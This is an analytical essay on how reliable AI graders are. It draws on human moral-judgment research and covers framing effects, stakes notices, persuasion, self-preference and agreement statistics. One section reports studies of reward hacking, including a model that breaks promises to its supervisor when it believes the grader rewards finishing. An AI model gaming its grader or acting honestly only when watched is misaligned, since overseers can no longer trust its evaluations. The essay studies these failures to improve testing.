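| Stranger first | Worse to a friend | 88% | 25% |
| Stranger first | Not worse | 12% | 0% |
| Friend first | Worse to a friend | 66% | 0% |
| Friend first | Not worse | 34% | 65% |

Someone who knew the order would have little reason to doubt the two judgments that went against its effect, but good reason to doubt a "not worse" from the friend-first group. A tester who writes a grader's prompt likewise knows its wording. If that wording raises the pass rate, the tester has more reason to doubt the passes than the fails.

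### How unsteady people are

*Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) is the largest survey of the evidence. It combines 146 experiments, with 49,564 participants, that compared positive descriptions of an outcome, such as lives saved, with negative ones, such as lives lost. In the best-known example, a disease is expected to kill 600 people. One programme saves 200 for certain, and another has a one-third chance of saving everyone. In the original study, 72% chose the certain option when the wording was that 200 people would be saved, but only 22% did when the wording was that 400 would die.

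McDonald and colleagues measured the average effect with Cohen's d, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. For studies that compared separate groups, d was 0.50, a medium effect by convention. But small studies with weak effects seemed to be missing, probably because journals are less likely to publish them. A statistical correction that filled in 93 missing results lowered d to 0.22, so the effect is probably real but considerably smaller than the published studies suggest.

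The size of the effect McDonald and colleagues report doesn't show that moral judgments are less reliable than Demaree-Cotton suggested, as they conclude. If attitudes follow a bell curve and opinion is evenly divided overall, a d of 0.50 means that about 60% of people agree in one frame and 40% in the other. That net shift of 20 points equals Demaree-Cotton's average, and a d of 0.22 gives a shift of about 9 points. The two surveys also cover mostly different effects, because hers consists largely of order effects. McDonald and colleagues' stronger objection is that she can't infer from a difference between groups how likely a particular person's judgment is to change.

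Expertise doesn't seem to make judgments much more stable. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, gave similar problems to 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Among the philosophers, 79% chose the gamble when the options mentioned deaths and 32% when they mentioned people saved, compared with 83% and 43% of the others. If one option really is better and the two descriptions are equivalent, the philosophers' 47-point shift implies an average error rate of at least 23.5% across the two descriptions.

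That second condition is open to dispute, since "200 people will be saved" could mean "at least 200". Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that experts familiar with such problems would know the numbers were exact and should therefore have shown a smaller effect. But neither these experts nor philosophers who said they already had stable opinions about the issue showed a smaller effect. Half the participants were told to consider other ways of describing each case and had to wait 15 seconds before answering. They took much longer than the rest, but their answers depended just as much on the framing.

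People also change their judgments when asked essentially the same question twice. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, asked 288 people about six dilemmas in which someone could sacrifice one person to save others, then asked again six to eight days later with only the characters' names changed. The two sets of ratings had an average correlation of 0.66. On a seven-point scale, 49% of the ratings changed and 14% crossed the midpoint. The ratings that crossed shifted by an average of 3.56 points, so these reversals were not just small movements around the midpoint.

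Such changes would be harmless if people made them for good reasons, but usually they don't seem to. A reasoned change should generally last, yet when 241 of the participants answered a third time, the odds of a reversal were about five times higher for judgments that had already reversed once. Only 16% of participants reported changing their mind after thinking about a dilemma or discussing it, and they accounted for a similarly small share of the changed ratings. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong concede that people often don't know why they changed their minds.

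If 14% of judgments reverse within a week under the same frame, some of the reversals in a study that changes the frame after a similar delay would have happened anyway. To measure the effect of framing, researchers need to repeat each frame as well as switch between frames, as Yorke did with GPT-4.1.

People can repair some of their inconsistencies if they see them. In the main experiment of *Fallible but improvable* (2026), 1,313 participants rated pairs of morally equivalent cases on a six-point scale. Their ratings differed in 62% of the pairs, though this includes differences of a single point. When participants answered again, those who saw each pair together fully resolved 52% of their inconsistencies, compared with 38% for those who saw the cases separately. Asking people whether their first answers were consistent did not clearly help further.

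A person's first answer may be a poor guide to the judgment they would reach after comparing cases. A tester could let a grader make a similar comparison by showing it two versions of an item together. But ratings that agree can still be wrong, because the grader could resolve a conflict by adopting the worse one.

### When the verdict stays but its strength changes

Andow argues that framing can be a problem even when it doesn't reverse any verdicts. Two people may both believe that it is wrong to claim benefits without a legal entitlement, and that the state should help people with certain disabilities. If one feels strongly about the first and the other about the second, they will probably design different benefits systems. A frame that changes the strength of their intuitions could therefore change their conclusions without changing any yes-or-no answer.

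His evidence is less clear than his argument. In one of his examples, changing the order of some trolley cases moved the average rating of one case from 3.24 to 2.12 on a six-point scale. Many people probably switched sides, because Demaree-Cotton's figures for the same case show that the share who thought the action wrong differed by 28 percentage points between the two orders. Both averages are on the same side of the midpoint, so on their own they can suggest that the frame changed only the strength of people's intuitions.

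How far a grader's scores move matters most when the size of a score affects what happens next. Suppose two answers pass at any score above 5. Under one wording they score 9 and 6, and under another they score 6 and 9. The pass-or-fail flip rate is zero, but training that favours the higher score would reinforce a different answer in each case. A tester who plans to use the scores therefore needs to measure how far they move as well as how often they cross the pass mark.

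### Measuring what philosophers had to estimate

An AI grader that starts each session afresh can't remember its earlier answers and try to match them, as a person might. A tester can therefore give it the same item in both frames, repeat each version several times, and count how often its judgment flips.

Suppose a grader passes 88 of 100 answers under one wording and 66 under another, matching the percentages in the car experiment. A philosopher comparing two groups of people would have only those totals. The tester also has the individual results:

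| | Passes under wording 2 | Fails under wording 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Passes under wording 1** | 60 | 28 |
| **Fails under wording 1** | 6 | 6 |

The net shift of 22 points implies an average error of at least 11%, but 34 verdicts changed, which raises the minimum to 17%. Of the 88 answers that passed under wording 1, 28 (32%) failed when the wording changed. If repeating a single wording flips ten verdicts per 100 answers, the change of wording accounts for roughly 24 of the 34 changes. The minimum error is still calculated from all 34, because random flips also produce wrong verdicts.

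The tester can also find out how the effects of several frames combine, which Demaree-Cotton left open. Two orders, two wordings and two scales give eight versions of each item, enough to show whether the effects add up, cancel out or concentrate on the same few items. Concentration matters because of another question she left open. A 20% average could mean that everyone's judgments depend on the frame a fifth of the time, or that a fifth of people's judgments always do. For a grader, the corresponding question is whether the flips are scattered or come mainly from one kind of item. If half the items never flip and the rest flip 40% of the time, the 20% average is too high for the first half and too low for the second.

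This also gives the tester the special evidence that Sinnott-Armstrong's wine buyer lacked, because it separates verdicts that stay the same across all eight versions from verdicts that change in three of them. If the tester has gold labels for a sample of each group, the tester can use each group's error rate instead of the grader's overall rate. These measurements apply only to the versions the tester tried, and a new model or a different kind of prompt could behave differently.

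### How much to tolerate

Measurement doesn't settle how much instability is acceptable. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong note that an error of a centimetre may not matter when building a garden shed but would when building a spaceship, and that an aeroplane needs to be more reliable than a skateboard. McDonald and colleagues say that the acceptable level of unreliability depends on the harm that mistakes could do. On this view, neither 80% nor 0.45 can serve as a general threshold.

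When a tester compares two systems, the size of the claimed difference matters as well. Suppose system A scores 70 and system B scores 67, and rewording the prompt can raise a score by 10 points. The wording effect is more than three times the gap, but whether it threatens the comparison depends on which scores it raises:

| | System A | System B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 70 | 67 | A leads by 3 |
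| New wording, raising both scores | 80 | 77 | A leads by 3 |
| New wording, raising only B's score | 70 | 77 | B leads by 7 |

In general,

new gap = old gap + effect on A − effect on B

If the new wording changes both systems' scores equally, A's lead stays the same, and the evidence that A is better is as strong as before. If the new wording raises only B's score, the claim that A is better depends on the choice of prompt. A 3-point lead under the original wording alone then doesn't support the claim, unless there is a good reason to prefer that wording.

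The tester therefore needs to know how much more rewording the prompt affects one system's ratings than another's. A large difference doesn't necessarily disqualify the ratings either. In Zhang's safety tests, rewording affected DeepSeek V3 so much more than GPT-4.1 that the gap between their rates of harmful responses must have varied by at least 22 points. No single figure for that gap is very reliable, but DeepSeek V3 came last under every prompt. That is good evidence for its place in the ranking, at least for that grader and that set of requests.

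Flips can also blur a comparison when a new wording has no average effect. If they are independent and equally likely in either direction, then

typical movement in a pass rate ≈ √(flip rate ÷ number of items)

With a flip rate of 20% and 500 items, each system's pass rate will typically move by about 2 points. If the flips for the two systems are independent, the gap between them will typically move by about 2.8 points, so a 3-point lead could easily vanish. With 10,000 items, the gap would typically move by only about 0.6 points. The same grader can therefore be too unstable for the small test but stable enough for the large one, although its individual verdicts are no better.

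When a single verdict decides what happens, the relevant figure is the chance that this verdict is wrong. Suppose a developer will release an answer if the grader passes it. Let H be the harm of releasing a bad answer and L the loss from holding back a good one. Releasing it has the lower expected cost only if

chance that the pass is wrong < L ÷ (L + H)

If releasing a bad answer is as serious a mistake as holding back a good one, the limit is 50%. If it is nine times as serious, the limit is 10%. Sinnott-Armstrong's limit of 45% would suit a developer for whom releasing a bad answer is only about 1.2 times as serious. That may be reasonable for a draft that someone will check, but not for unsupervised medical advice.

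A flip rate of 20% means that the average error rate is at least 10%. If the passes are no more accurate than the average verdict, the developer with the 10% limit can't rely on a pass alone. But a low flip rate doesn't prove that the error rate is low. The seven graders that Chen and colleagues tested changed only about 5% of their verdicts after irrelevant edits, but were wrong at least 34% of the time on pairs where an edit turned a sound claim into an overstatement.

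## Stakes, pressure and self-interest

A court would normally replace a judge who faced a threat, repeatedly heard from one side in private, or was related to the defendant. Rawls similarly set aside the verdicts of judges with a stake in the outcome. Researchers have measured how much similar circumstances change an AI grader's verdicts.

### Telling the grader what is at stake

*Context Over Content* (Gupta, Nair and colleagues, 2026) tested whether graders become more lenient when their scores have consequences for the system they are grading. It used a fixed set of 1,520 responses to requests from two safety benchmarks, HarmBench and WildGuard, and from MT-Bench. The responses to the safety benchmarks were split equally between safe and helpful answers, refusals, openly harmful answers and borderline ones, such as an answer that presents dangerous chemistry as general knowledge and leaves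 out the safety advice.

Three graders (Qwen2.5-72B, DeepSeek-V3 and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1) labelled the responses safe or unsafe under four sets of standing instructions, for a reported total of 18,240 verdicts. One set was neutral. Each of the others added a short notice about what would happen to the graded models. One said that low scorers would be retrained, another that they would be permanently shut down, and the third that high scorers would be released to millions of users.

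DeepSeek-R1 showed the largest drop on the safety benchmarks. It labelled 33.1% of the borderline HarmBench answers unsafe under the neutral instructions, but only 23.3% when the notice mentioned release to millions of users, a difference of about 15 answers in 150. The average shift was much smaller, between 2.2 and 3.5 percentage points towards "safe", depending on the grader and the notice. Gupta and colleagues had expected the release notice to make graders stricter, but on average it too made them more lenient.

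The statistical case for a general leniency is weaker than it looks. Gupta and colleagues made 72 comparisons with the neutral instructions on the safety benchmarks. They report that 58 moved towards leniency or stayed the same, which they calculate would happen by chance less than once in 1,000 times. That calculation counts unchanged results as lenient, and their detailed results give slightly different totals:

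| Benchmark | More lenient | Unchanged | Stricter |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 30 | 3 | 3 |
| WildGuard | 16 | 7 | 13 |
| Both | 46 | 10 | 16 |

Even excluding the unchanged results, 46 lenient results out of 62 would be very unlikely if each comparison were an independent coin toss. But the comparisons aren't independent, because each neutral result is the baseline for three of them. For example, DeepSeek-V3 labelled one of 150 HarmBench refusals unsafe under the neutral instructions and none under any of the notices, so that single verdict produced three "lenient" results. The shift also varies by benchmark. It is clear on HarmBench, but on WildGuard, Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek-R1 became stricter in 12 comparisons and more lenient in only six.

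The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the stakes either. The neutral instructions contained no notice, so any added text calling the evaluation important might have had the same effect. All three notices had similar average effects, whether they threatened the graded model or offered it a reward, which fits this explanation. Adding a notice that mentions no consequences would help to test this. Repeating the neutral instructions would also show how many verdicts change by chance, especially for DeepSeek-R1, which ran with random sampling.

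Gupta and colleagues also conclude that the influence is invisible, because DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning never mentioned the stakes. They searched the reasoning behind a reported 4,560 verdicts for a list of words and phrases and found no matches. This search would miss a paraphrase such as "a harsh verdict could hurt this model". It also may not have worked, because the list included ordinary words such as "production" and "consequence", which should appear by chance in thousands of passages about dangerous or illegal activity. The number of verdicts is doubtful too, since the detailed results list only 9 to 13 DeepSeek-R1 verdicts per MT-Bench comparison, where there should be 80.

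A tester can estimate how much pressure weakens a verdict as evidence by comparing likelihood ratios with and without it. Under the neutral instructions, DeepSeek-R1 called 90.6% of the safe HarmBench answers safe, but also 66.9% of the borderline ones. Its "safe" verdict therefore had a likelihood ratio of about 1.35 in favour of a safe answer over a borderline one. That was already poor evidence, and the release notice reduced the ratio to 1.2.

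Leniency can make a verdict more informative. With the retraining notice, Qwen2.5 flagged fewer borderline HarmBench answers (32.7% instead of 38.7%) and fewer safe ones (7.3% instead of 10.0%). The drop for safe answers was proportionally larger, so the likelihood ratio of its "unsafe" verdict rose from 3.9 to 4.5.

The evidence therefore supports modestly discounting these older graders' ratings when the prompt mentions consequences, but it does not establish the cause. Testers can easily leave out any mention of consequences, although a capable grader may still infer how its rating will be used.

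### Arguing with the grader

*Jagged Judges* (Meta, 2026) measured how often AI graders change their first verdict when someone objects to it. The study tested nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 14 grading tasks. The tasks covered safety, toxicity, political answers and the detection of AI-written text, with both binary verdicts and five-point scales.

| What followed the first verdict | Share of verdicts that changed |
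|---|---|
| Trivial perturbations, such as repeating the request or adding a random string | 2–9%, depending on the model |
| Scripted objections, repeated over ten turns | 25–71%, depending on the task |
| Another language model that adapted its arguments over up to ten turns | 62–91%, depending on the task |

The scripted objections ranged from mild doubt to the claim that others had reached the opposite verdict. The 25–71% range matches the results for two-way verdicts under one script. The same script changed 19–66% of verdicts on the five-point scale, counting only changes of at least two points. Some scripts changed as few as 2% of the verdicts on a task.

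The highest range also needs careful reading. Three models each tried to persuade the grader in separate conversations, and the researchers counted a verdict as changed if any of them succeeded. On average, a single persuader had changed 54.5% of two-way verdicts and 44.5% of five-point ones by the tenth turn, still far more than trivial perturbations did.

The researchers deliberately chose items on which they expected graders to be uncertain. To measure the effect of this choice, they repeated one task, two-way safety verdicts on WildGuard, with 100 unselected items. Scripted objections changed 12.4% to 19.6% of these verdicts, 5.3 to 12.7 percentage points fewer than with the selected items. Adaptive persuaders changed about the same share as before, 70.3% compared with 69.7%. The choice of items therefore inflates the scripted rates, but it doesn't explain why graders changed their verdicts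 under persistent argument, at least on that task.

A grader that gives consistent verdicts may still change them under pressure, and a tester who only reruns the same prompt will miss this. Claude Opus 4.6 was the steadiest of the nine models under trivial perturbations, changing 2% of its verdicts, but it changed 44% under sustained pressure. The reasoning version of Grok 4.1 was the least steady under trivial perturbations, changing 9%, but it changed only about 19% under pressure, the fewest of any model.

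A grader that changes its verdict in response to an argument may be right to do so. Where gold labels existed, 56% to 63% of the changes under scripted objections moved away from the correct verdict, as did 70% of those under adaptive persuasion, so pressure made the graders less accurate overall. But these percentages don't show that the graders ignored the merits of the arguments, because a grader that is usually right has more correct verdicts than incorrect ones to change.

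Suppose a grader is right about 70 of 100 answers, and objections change 40 of its verdicts. If 60% of the changes are for the worse, it abandons 24 correct verdicts and 16 wrong ones:

| First verdict | Number | Changed | Share changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 70 | 24 | 34% |
| Wrong | 30 | 16 | 53% |

In this example, the grader's accuracy falls from 70% to 62% after objections, even though it is more likely to abandon a wrong verdict than a correct one. A tester should therefore keep the first verdict but trust it less if the grader later abandoned it. Whether this applies to real graders depends on their accuracy before the objections, which can't be determined from the percentages alone.

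Most graders never face an objection, because the tester asks for one verdict and ends the session. *Jagged Judges* acknowledges this and recommends the trivial perturbations as the most relevant test for such graders. Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, give another reason not to apply the conversational rates to them. They took multiple-choice questions on which two models disagreed and showed one model the other's answer, either as a user's objection to its earlier answer or side by side with that answer. Models accepted the opposing answer more often when it came as an objection. A grader that gives way in conversation may therefore do better when it sees both positions at once.

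A grader that is asked only once can still be swayed by argument. Kim and Khashabi also found that models yielded to an objection more often when it included detailed reasoning, even if its conclusion was wrong. Many answers that graders read contain such reasoning, and an AI agent's record of its work may include a defence of what it did. A tester can't treat this reasoning as irrelevant text, since the grader is often supposed to assess it. The best check is to include well-argued wrong answers among the items with gold labels.

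Yielding matters more directly if the grader takes part in a discussion. *Jagged Judges* gives the example of an automated moderation system that lets the affected person, or a language model acting for them, argue against a decision on appeal. In such cases, the tester should measure accuracy both before and after the discussion. The tester can easily spot some of the at-risk verdicts in advance, because graders yielded most often on items where the nine models' first verdicts differed.

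### Favouring its own answers

Graders often assess answers from the same model or a related one. Self-preference is the tendency to rate such answers more favourably than their quality warrants. In 2024 Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported that language models could recognise their own summaries of news articles, and that models better at this favoured their own summaries more. However, *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) points out that a strong model may choose its own answers simply because they are better.

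*Beyond the Surface* (2025) tried to control for real differences in quality by subtracting a gold score from the score a grader gave its own answer. But a grader can overrate its own bad answer without favouring itself. If it couldn't solve a mathematics problem, it may be unable to tell which of two solutions is correct, whoever wrote them.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, designed a control for this. They took cases in which the grader's own answer was worse than a competitor's, then replaced it with another model's answer that was also worse than the competitor's. The measure is

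self-preference = chance of choosing its own inferior answer − chance of choosing another model's inferior answer

On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Llama 3.3 70B chose its own wrong answers 65.4% of the time and other models' wrong answers about 42% of the time, a self-preference of 23.3 percentage points. On a set of mathematics problems, the smaller Llama 3.1 8B chose its own wrong answers 32.9% of the time and other models' slightly more often.

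Roytburg and colleagues reran four earlier experiments with this control, mostly on older models. On average it accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that the original methods measured, and half of the results lost statistical significance. In their rerun of the 2024 summary experiment, GPT-4 chose its own inferior summaries 17.8 to 22.8 percentage points less often than other models' inferior ones. This result is less certain because another language model, GPT-5, decided which summaries were inferior. Larger models tended to keep more of their self-preference after the control, so the average isn't a safe correction for any particular grader.

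Graders may also favour models from their own family. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had models from four families compare one another's answers in pairs, without letting any model judge its own. To measure favouritism, they compared the support each family received from its own grader with the support it received from the other three families' graders. Subtracting a grader's support for other families from its support for its own would make a strong family look biased, because its answers deserve to win more often. In the table, support is the percentage of comparisons won, counting a tie as half a win.

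| Family | Support from its own grader | Support from the other graders | Family preference | Result of the obvious calculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0 | 54.4 | 7.6 | 16.0 |
| Gemma 2 | 54.3 | 45.9 | 8.4 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2 | 50.9 | 3.4 | 5.6 |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7 | 42.1 | 7.6 | −0.4 |

Qwen and Yi have the same family preference. The obvious calculation exaggerates it for Qwen, whose answers were the strongest, and hides it for Yi, whose answers were the weakest. Adding human quality judgments to the analysis barely changed the effect, although the two annotators agreed on only about two thirds of the items.

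Familiarity may explain part of the preference. Each grader could predict text from its own family more easily, and controlling for this in a statistical model reduced the preference by 61%. Awuni and colleagues don't claim that predictability causes the preference. The AI models they tested are old, so the effect sizes may not apply to current ones.

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on a task with no writing style to recognise. Ten models each chose 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200, and all ten rated the selections on a seven-point scale without knowing which model had made them. Kimi K2.6 rated its own selections 1.09 points higher than the other models' selections, but nearly all the other graders also ranked them among the best. After Chae and colleagues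 adjusted for quality and each grader's severity, and excluded two graders that barely varied their scores, the average self-preference was 0.003 points.

That result doesn't rule out self-preference in ordinary grading, because the task removed writing style, which may be what a grader responds to. The average was also near zero even though an analysis of all ten graders found large differences between them.

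Chae and colleagues then told the graders who had made each selection, sometimes falsely. Selections labelled as the grader's own scored 0.43 points higher on average than those labelled as another model's, regardless of who had really made them. All ten graders favoured selections labelled as their own. Labelling a research proposal as the grader's own raised its overall rating by about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale but lowered its feasibility rating. Hiding authorship is therefore a sensible precaution, particularly in systems that ask a model to assess and revise its own draft.

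AI graders can favor their own answers even when the criteria are precise. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had 12 models judge whether answers met requirements that a program could check, such as passing a software test. GPT-5 wrongly passed its own failing code at about 20 times the rate for unrelated models' failing code. The ratio overstates the problem, because GPT-5 was right on 97% of all the coding verdicts. A strong model's failures may also be harder to spot than a weak model's, although Pombal and colleagues report that self-preference persists when they control for difficulty.

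On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations graded with more subjective checklists, self-preference distorted models' scores by up to 10 points out of 100. GPT-5 overrated itself by about 4 points compared with a panel of graders, though some of that gap may reflect mistakes in the panel's majority verdict. Llama 4 Maverick, however, was less likely to overrate its own answers than those of unrelated models.

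These studies justify discounting comparisons in which the grader is related to only one of the systems. In Awuni and colleagues' experiment, graders favoured models from their own family by an average of 6.7 percentage points, which is larger than eight of the nine gaps between neighbouring models in the top ten of one AlpacaEval ranking. A grader related to one of two neighbouring models could easily reverse their order.

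### When the rating is the training target

A rating can also lose its value as evidence because of what the graded model has learned. When ratings serve as rewards, training encourages bad answers that the grader happens to overrate, along with good ones. This can happen without the model intending it or even representing the grader.

Suppose half of a model's answers are good, and the grader passes 90% of the good ones and 30% of the bad ones. Training then replaces many of the bad answers with equally bad ones that the grader tends to pass:

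| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Good answers | 50% | 50% |
| Good answers that pass | 90% | 90% |
| Bad answers that pass | 30% | 80% |
| Overall pass rate | 60% | 85% |
| Chance that a passing answer is good | 75% | 53% |

The pass rate has risen by 25 points without any improvement in quality. The grader hasn't changed and would still be as accurate as before on the original answers, so a tester who validated it on those answers would trust its ratings of the trained model too much. Training usually improves some answers as well, but a tester can't tell from the grader's pass rate alone how much of the rise is real.

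A different problem arises if the model learns to do whatever it believes the grader rewards. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They point out that when the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeking model behaves exactly like one that follows the developers' intentions. To tell the two apart, the researchers, from OpenAI and the testing company Apollo Research, gave copies of a model opposite beliefs about the grader.

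Researchers took snapshots from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training, and trained copies of them on invented documents, such as articles and memos. In one version, the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI leaders who preferred honesty. The other version reversed these preferences. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to its supervisor. The table shows how often the copies broke the promise.

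| Snapshot | Believed the grader rewarded finishing | Believed the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

By the late stage, the model's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader wanted. In separate tests of coding style, snapshots sided with the grader more often as training went on. Their choices between other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little, which suggests that training increased the grader's influence in particular rather than the model's general suggestibility. The rates don't describe the released o3, and the trend was weaker on some tests.

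The late snapshot that believed the grader rewarded honesty kept its promise in 91% of trials, and a grader that rated those trials as honest would have been right. But those ratings would be weak evidence that the model will be honest when it expects a different reward, because the other copy, which expected one, kept its promise only 13% of the time.

A grader that played no part in training can expose answers that exploited the old grader's mistakes, provided it doesn't make the same mistakes. It won't reveal conduct that depends on the model's beliefs about what graders reward, because the model would behave just as well for the new grader. To detect that conduct, a tester has to vary those beliefs, as Højmark and colleagues did, or find evidence of how the model behaves when it doesn't expect to be graded.

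## Low agreement with human raters and with other graders

Testers usually check a grader by comparing its ratings with those of people or other models. Agreement figures can make a grader look more or less reliable than it is, because they also depend on the test items and because several graders may make the same mistake.

### Agreement beyond chance

Two raters who guess will still agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

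kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two raters would agree if they assigned their labels at random but each used every label as often as it actually did. If a grader and a human rater each pass half the answers, by chance they would both pass an answer 25% of the time and both fail it 25% of the time, so chance agreement is 50%. If they actually agree on 85% of the answers, kappa is (0.85 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) = 0.70.

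Krippendorff's alpha also corrects for chance agreement, but it works for any number of raters and can treat large disagreements on an ordered scale as worse than small ones. The usual version for numerical scores squares the difference, so a 1 against a 5 counts sixteen times as much as a 4 against a 5. Alpha calculates chance agreement from the raters' pooled labels, while kappa uses each rater's own rates. Suppose a human rater passes 70 of 100 answers, and a grader passes the same 70 plus 20 more. They agree on 80%. Chance agreement is 66% for kappa and about 68% for alpha, which makes kappa 0.41 and alpha 0.38. Alpha is lower because it penalizes the grader for passing more answers than the human did.

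Many papers call a kappa from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". The statisticians Richard Landis and Gary Koch proposed these bands in 1977 and admitted the divisions were arbitrary. The usual minimum of 0.8 for alpha comes from Klaus Krippendorff, who accepted 0.667 for tentative conclusions. None of these conventions reflects how serious a wrong rating would be in a particular use.

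A few verdicts can move a grader's kappa from one agreement band to another. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), GPT-4o marked answers to quiz questions, and two of the researchers each checked the same 235 verdicts. GPT-4o agreed with one of them on 90.2% (kappa 0.814, "almost perfect") and with the other on 86.0% (kappa 0.733, "substantial"), a difference of about ten answers.

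### Skewed labels

Kappa also depends on the mix of good and bad answers. The table describes a grader that always passes 95% of good answers and fails 95% of bad ones.

| Share of answers that are bad | Agreement with gold labels | Kappa | Chance that a failed answer is bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 0.90 | 95% |
| 5% | 95% | 0.63 | 50% |
| 1% | 95% | 0.26 | 16% |

The low kappa in the last row matters to anyone who plans to act on the grader's fails, because most of them would be false alarms. But the grader is no worse at telling good answers from bad, since the likelihood ratio of a fail is 19 in every row. A tester who knows the error rates for good and bad answers separately can calculate how the grader would perform on any mix of the two, which isn't possible from kappa alone.

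RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs with one answer marked as better, is an extreme case. *Reliability without Validity* reports that the standard software for loading it puts the better answer first in every pair, so the gold label is always "A". A grader that answers "A" on 99% of the pairs is right 99% of the time, but its chance agreement is also 99%, so its kappa is zero. With the order of each pair shuffled, the paper reports kappas from 0.616 to 0.898 across graders.

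Nor does kappa show which verdicts to discount. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) compared a grader's verdicts on answers to legal questions with those of human raters, who had the official answers in front of them:

| | Human raters: correct | Human raters: incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| **Grader: correct** | 61.2% | 0.9% |
| **Grader: incorrect** | 10.8% | 27.1% |

The grader agrees with the human raters on 88.3% of answers, and kappa comes to about 0.74. In nearly all the disagreements, the grader rejected an answer that the human raters accepted, sometimes because an accurate answer was not specific enough for it. If the human raters were right, a "correct" from this grader has a likelihood ratio of about 26, and an "incorrect" has a ratio of about 6. A tester should therefore discount its rejections more than its acceptances, whereas Zhu's lenient grader required a larger discount on acceptances.

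### Twenty-one graders on three benchmarks

*Reliability without Validity* tested 21 models from nine providers as graders and collected about 541,000 verdicts at temperature 0. It used 2,391 comparisons from MT-Bench (where the reference is an expert's preference), 350 pairs from JudgeBench (where one answer is objectively correct), and 2,981 pairs from RewardBench.

Its most prominent finding is that raw agreement on MT-Bench exceeded kappa by 34 to 41 percentage points for every grader. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a raw agreement of 84.9% and a kappa of 0.511. Balanced labels lower chance agreement, but the paper says that MT-Bench's balanced labels (first answer better, second answer better, or tie) raise it, and that this explains the size of the gap. With three equally common labels, chance agreement is 33%, and a raw agreement of 85% would give a kappa of 0.775, whereas the paper gives 0.48.

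The treatment of ties is a better explanation. The raw figure leaves out every comparison that the human rater called a tie, but kappa apparently includes them. Suppose human raters call 20 of 100 comparisons a tie, while the grader always picks a winner and matches them on 85% of the other 80. Agreement is then 85% without the ties and 68% with them. Chance agreement with the ties included is 40%, which gives a kappa of 0.47.

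When there are two equally common labels, kappa is twice the raw agreement minus 1, so the correction for chance alone produces a gap between raw agreement and kappa equal to the error rate. As a check, the table compares that gap with the average gap reported for the 21 graders on the other two benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Average raw agreement | Gap from chance correction alone | Reported gap |
|---|---|---|---|
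| RewardBench | 91.2% | 8.8 points | 10.2 points |
| JudgeBench | 79.1% | 20.9 points | 23.7 points |
| MT-Bench | 83.1% | 16.9 points | 38.6 points |

Chance correction accounts for nearly all of the gap on the two benchmarks whose reference labels include no ties. On MT-Bench it leaves about 22 points unexplained, more than half of the gap. The paper's alpha figures also fit an explanation based on ties. Alpha falls below kappa when two raters use their labels at different rates, as they would if the grader called fewer ties than the other rater. Alpha is lower than kappa for all 21 graders on MT-Bench, and the two match to three decimal places for all 21 on RewardBench.

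In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85% of comparisons when ties were excluded and 66% when they were included. If chance agreement is one third, 66% corresponds to a kappa of 0.49. In *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025), GPT-4.1 called only 4.25% of single-turn comparisons a tie, so it must have disagreed with human raters on most of the comparisons they called ties.

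Graders and people disagree about when two answers are equally good. That matters if the tester needs to detect ties, but it is a poor reason to discount the grader's choice between answers that people can tell apart. Any report of agreement should state how it counted ties, because the method can greatly change the result. In *Single- vs. Dual-Prompt Dialogue Generation with LLMs for Job Interviews* (2025), GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 compared generated job interviews and gave the same verdict on 30.5% of one set of comparisons. Counting a tie as compatible with either winner raised their agreement to 86.5%.

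The ranking of graders also changed between benchmarks. Llama 3.3 70B had the fifth-highest kappa on MT-Bench and the 20th on JudgeBench, while MiniMax M2.7 went from 17th to fifth. Some of this movement is probably noise, since all 21 kappas on MT-Bench lie between 0.376 and 0.511 and neighbours in the ranking differ by less than 0.01 on average. The spread on JudgeBench, from 0.271 to 0.875, is too wide to be noise. Agreement with human preferences on MT-Bench barely distinguished Llama 3.3 70B from Claude Opus 4.6 (84.1% and 84.8%), but on JudgeBench they identified the correct answer in 66.4% and 95.6% of pairs.

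Two graders agreed very closely with themselves across repeated runs on MT-Bench but had a strong position bias. Qwen 3 8B had an alpha of 0.992 and a reported position bias of 0.192, and Gemini 2.5 Flash had an alpha of 0.988 and a reported bias of 0.125. These bias figures are puzzling because a grader that sees every pair in both orders and always picks a winner can't have a net bias above half its flip rate, and the flip rates were only 18.9% and 12.2%. The flip rates still show that order affected the verdicts, because graders this consistent would hardly ever change their verdicts by chance.

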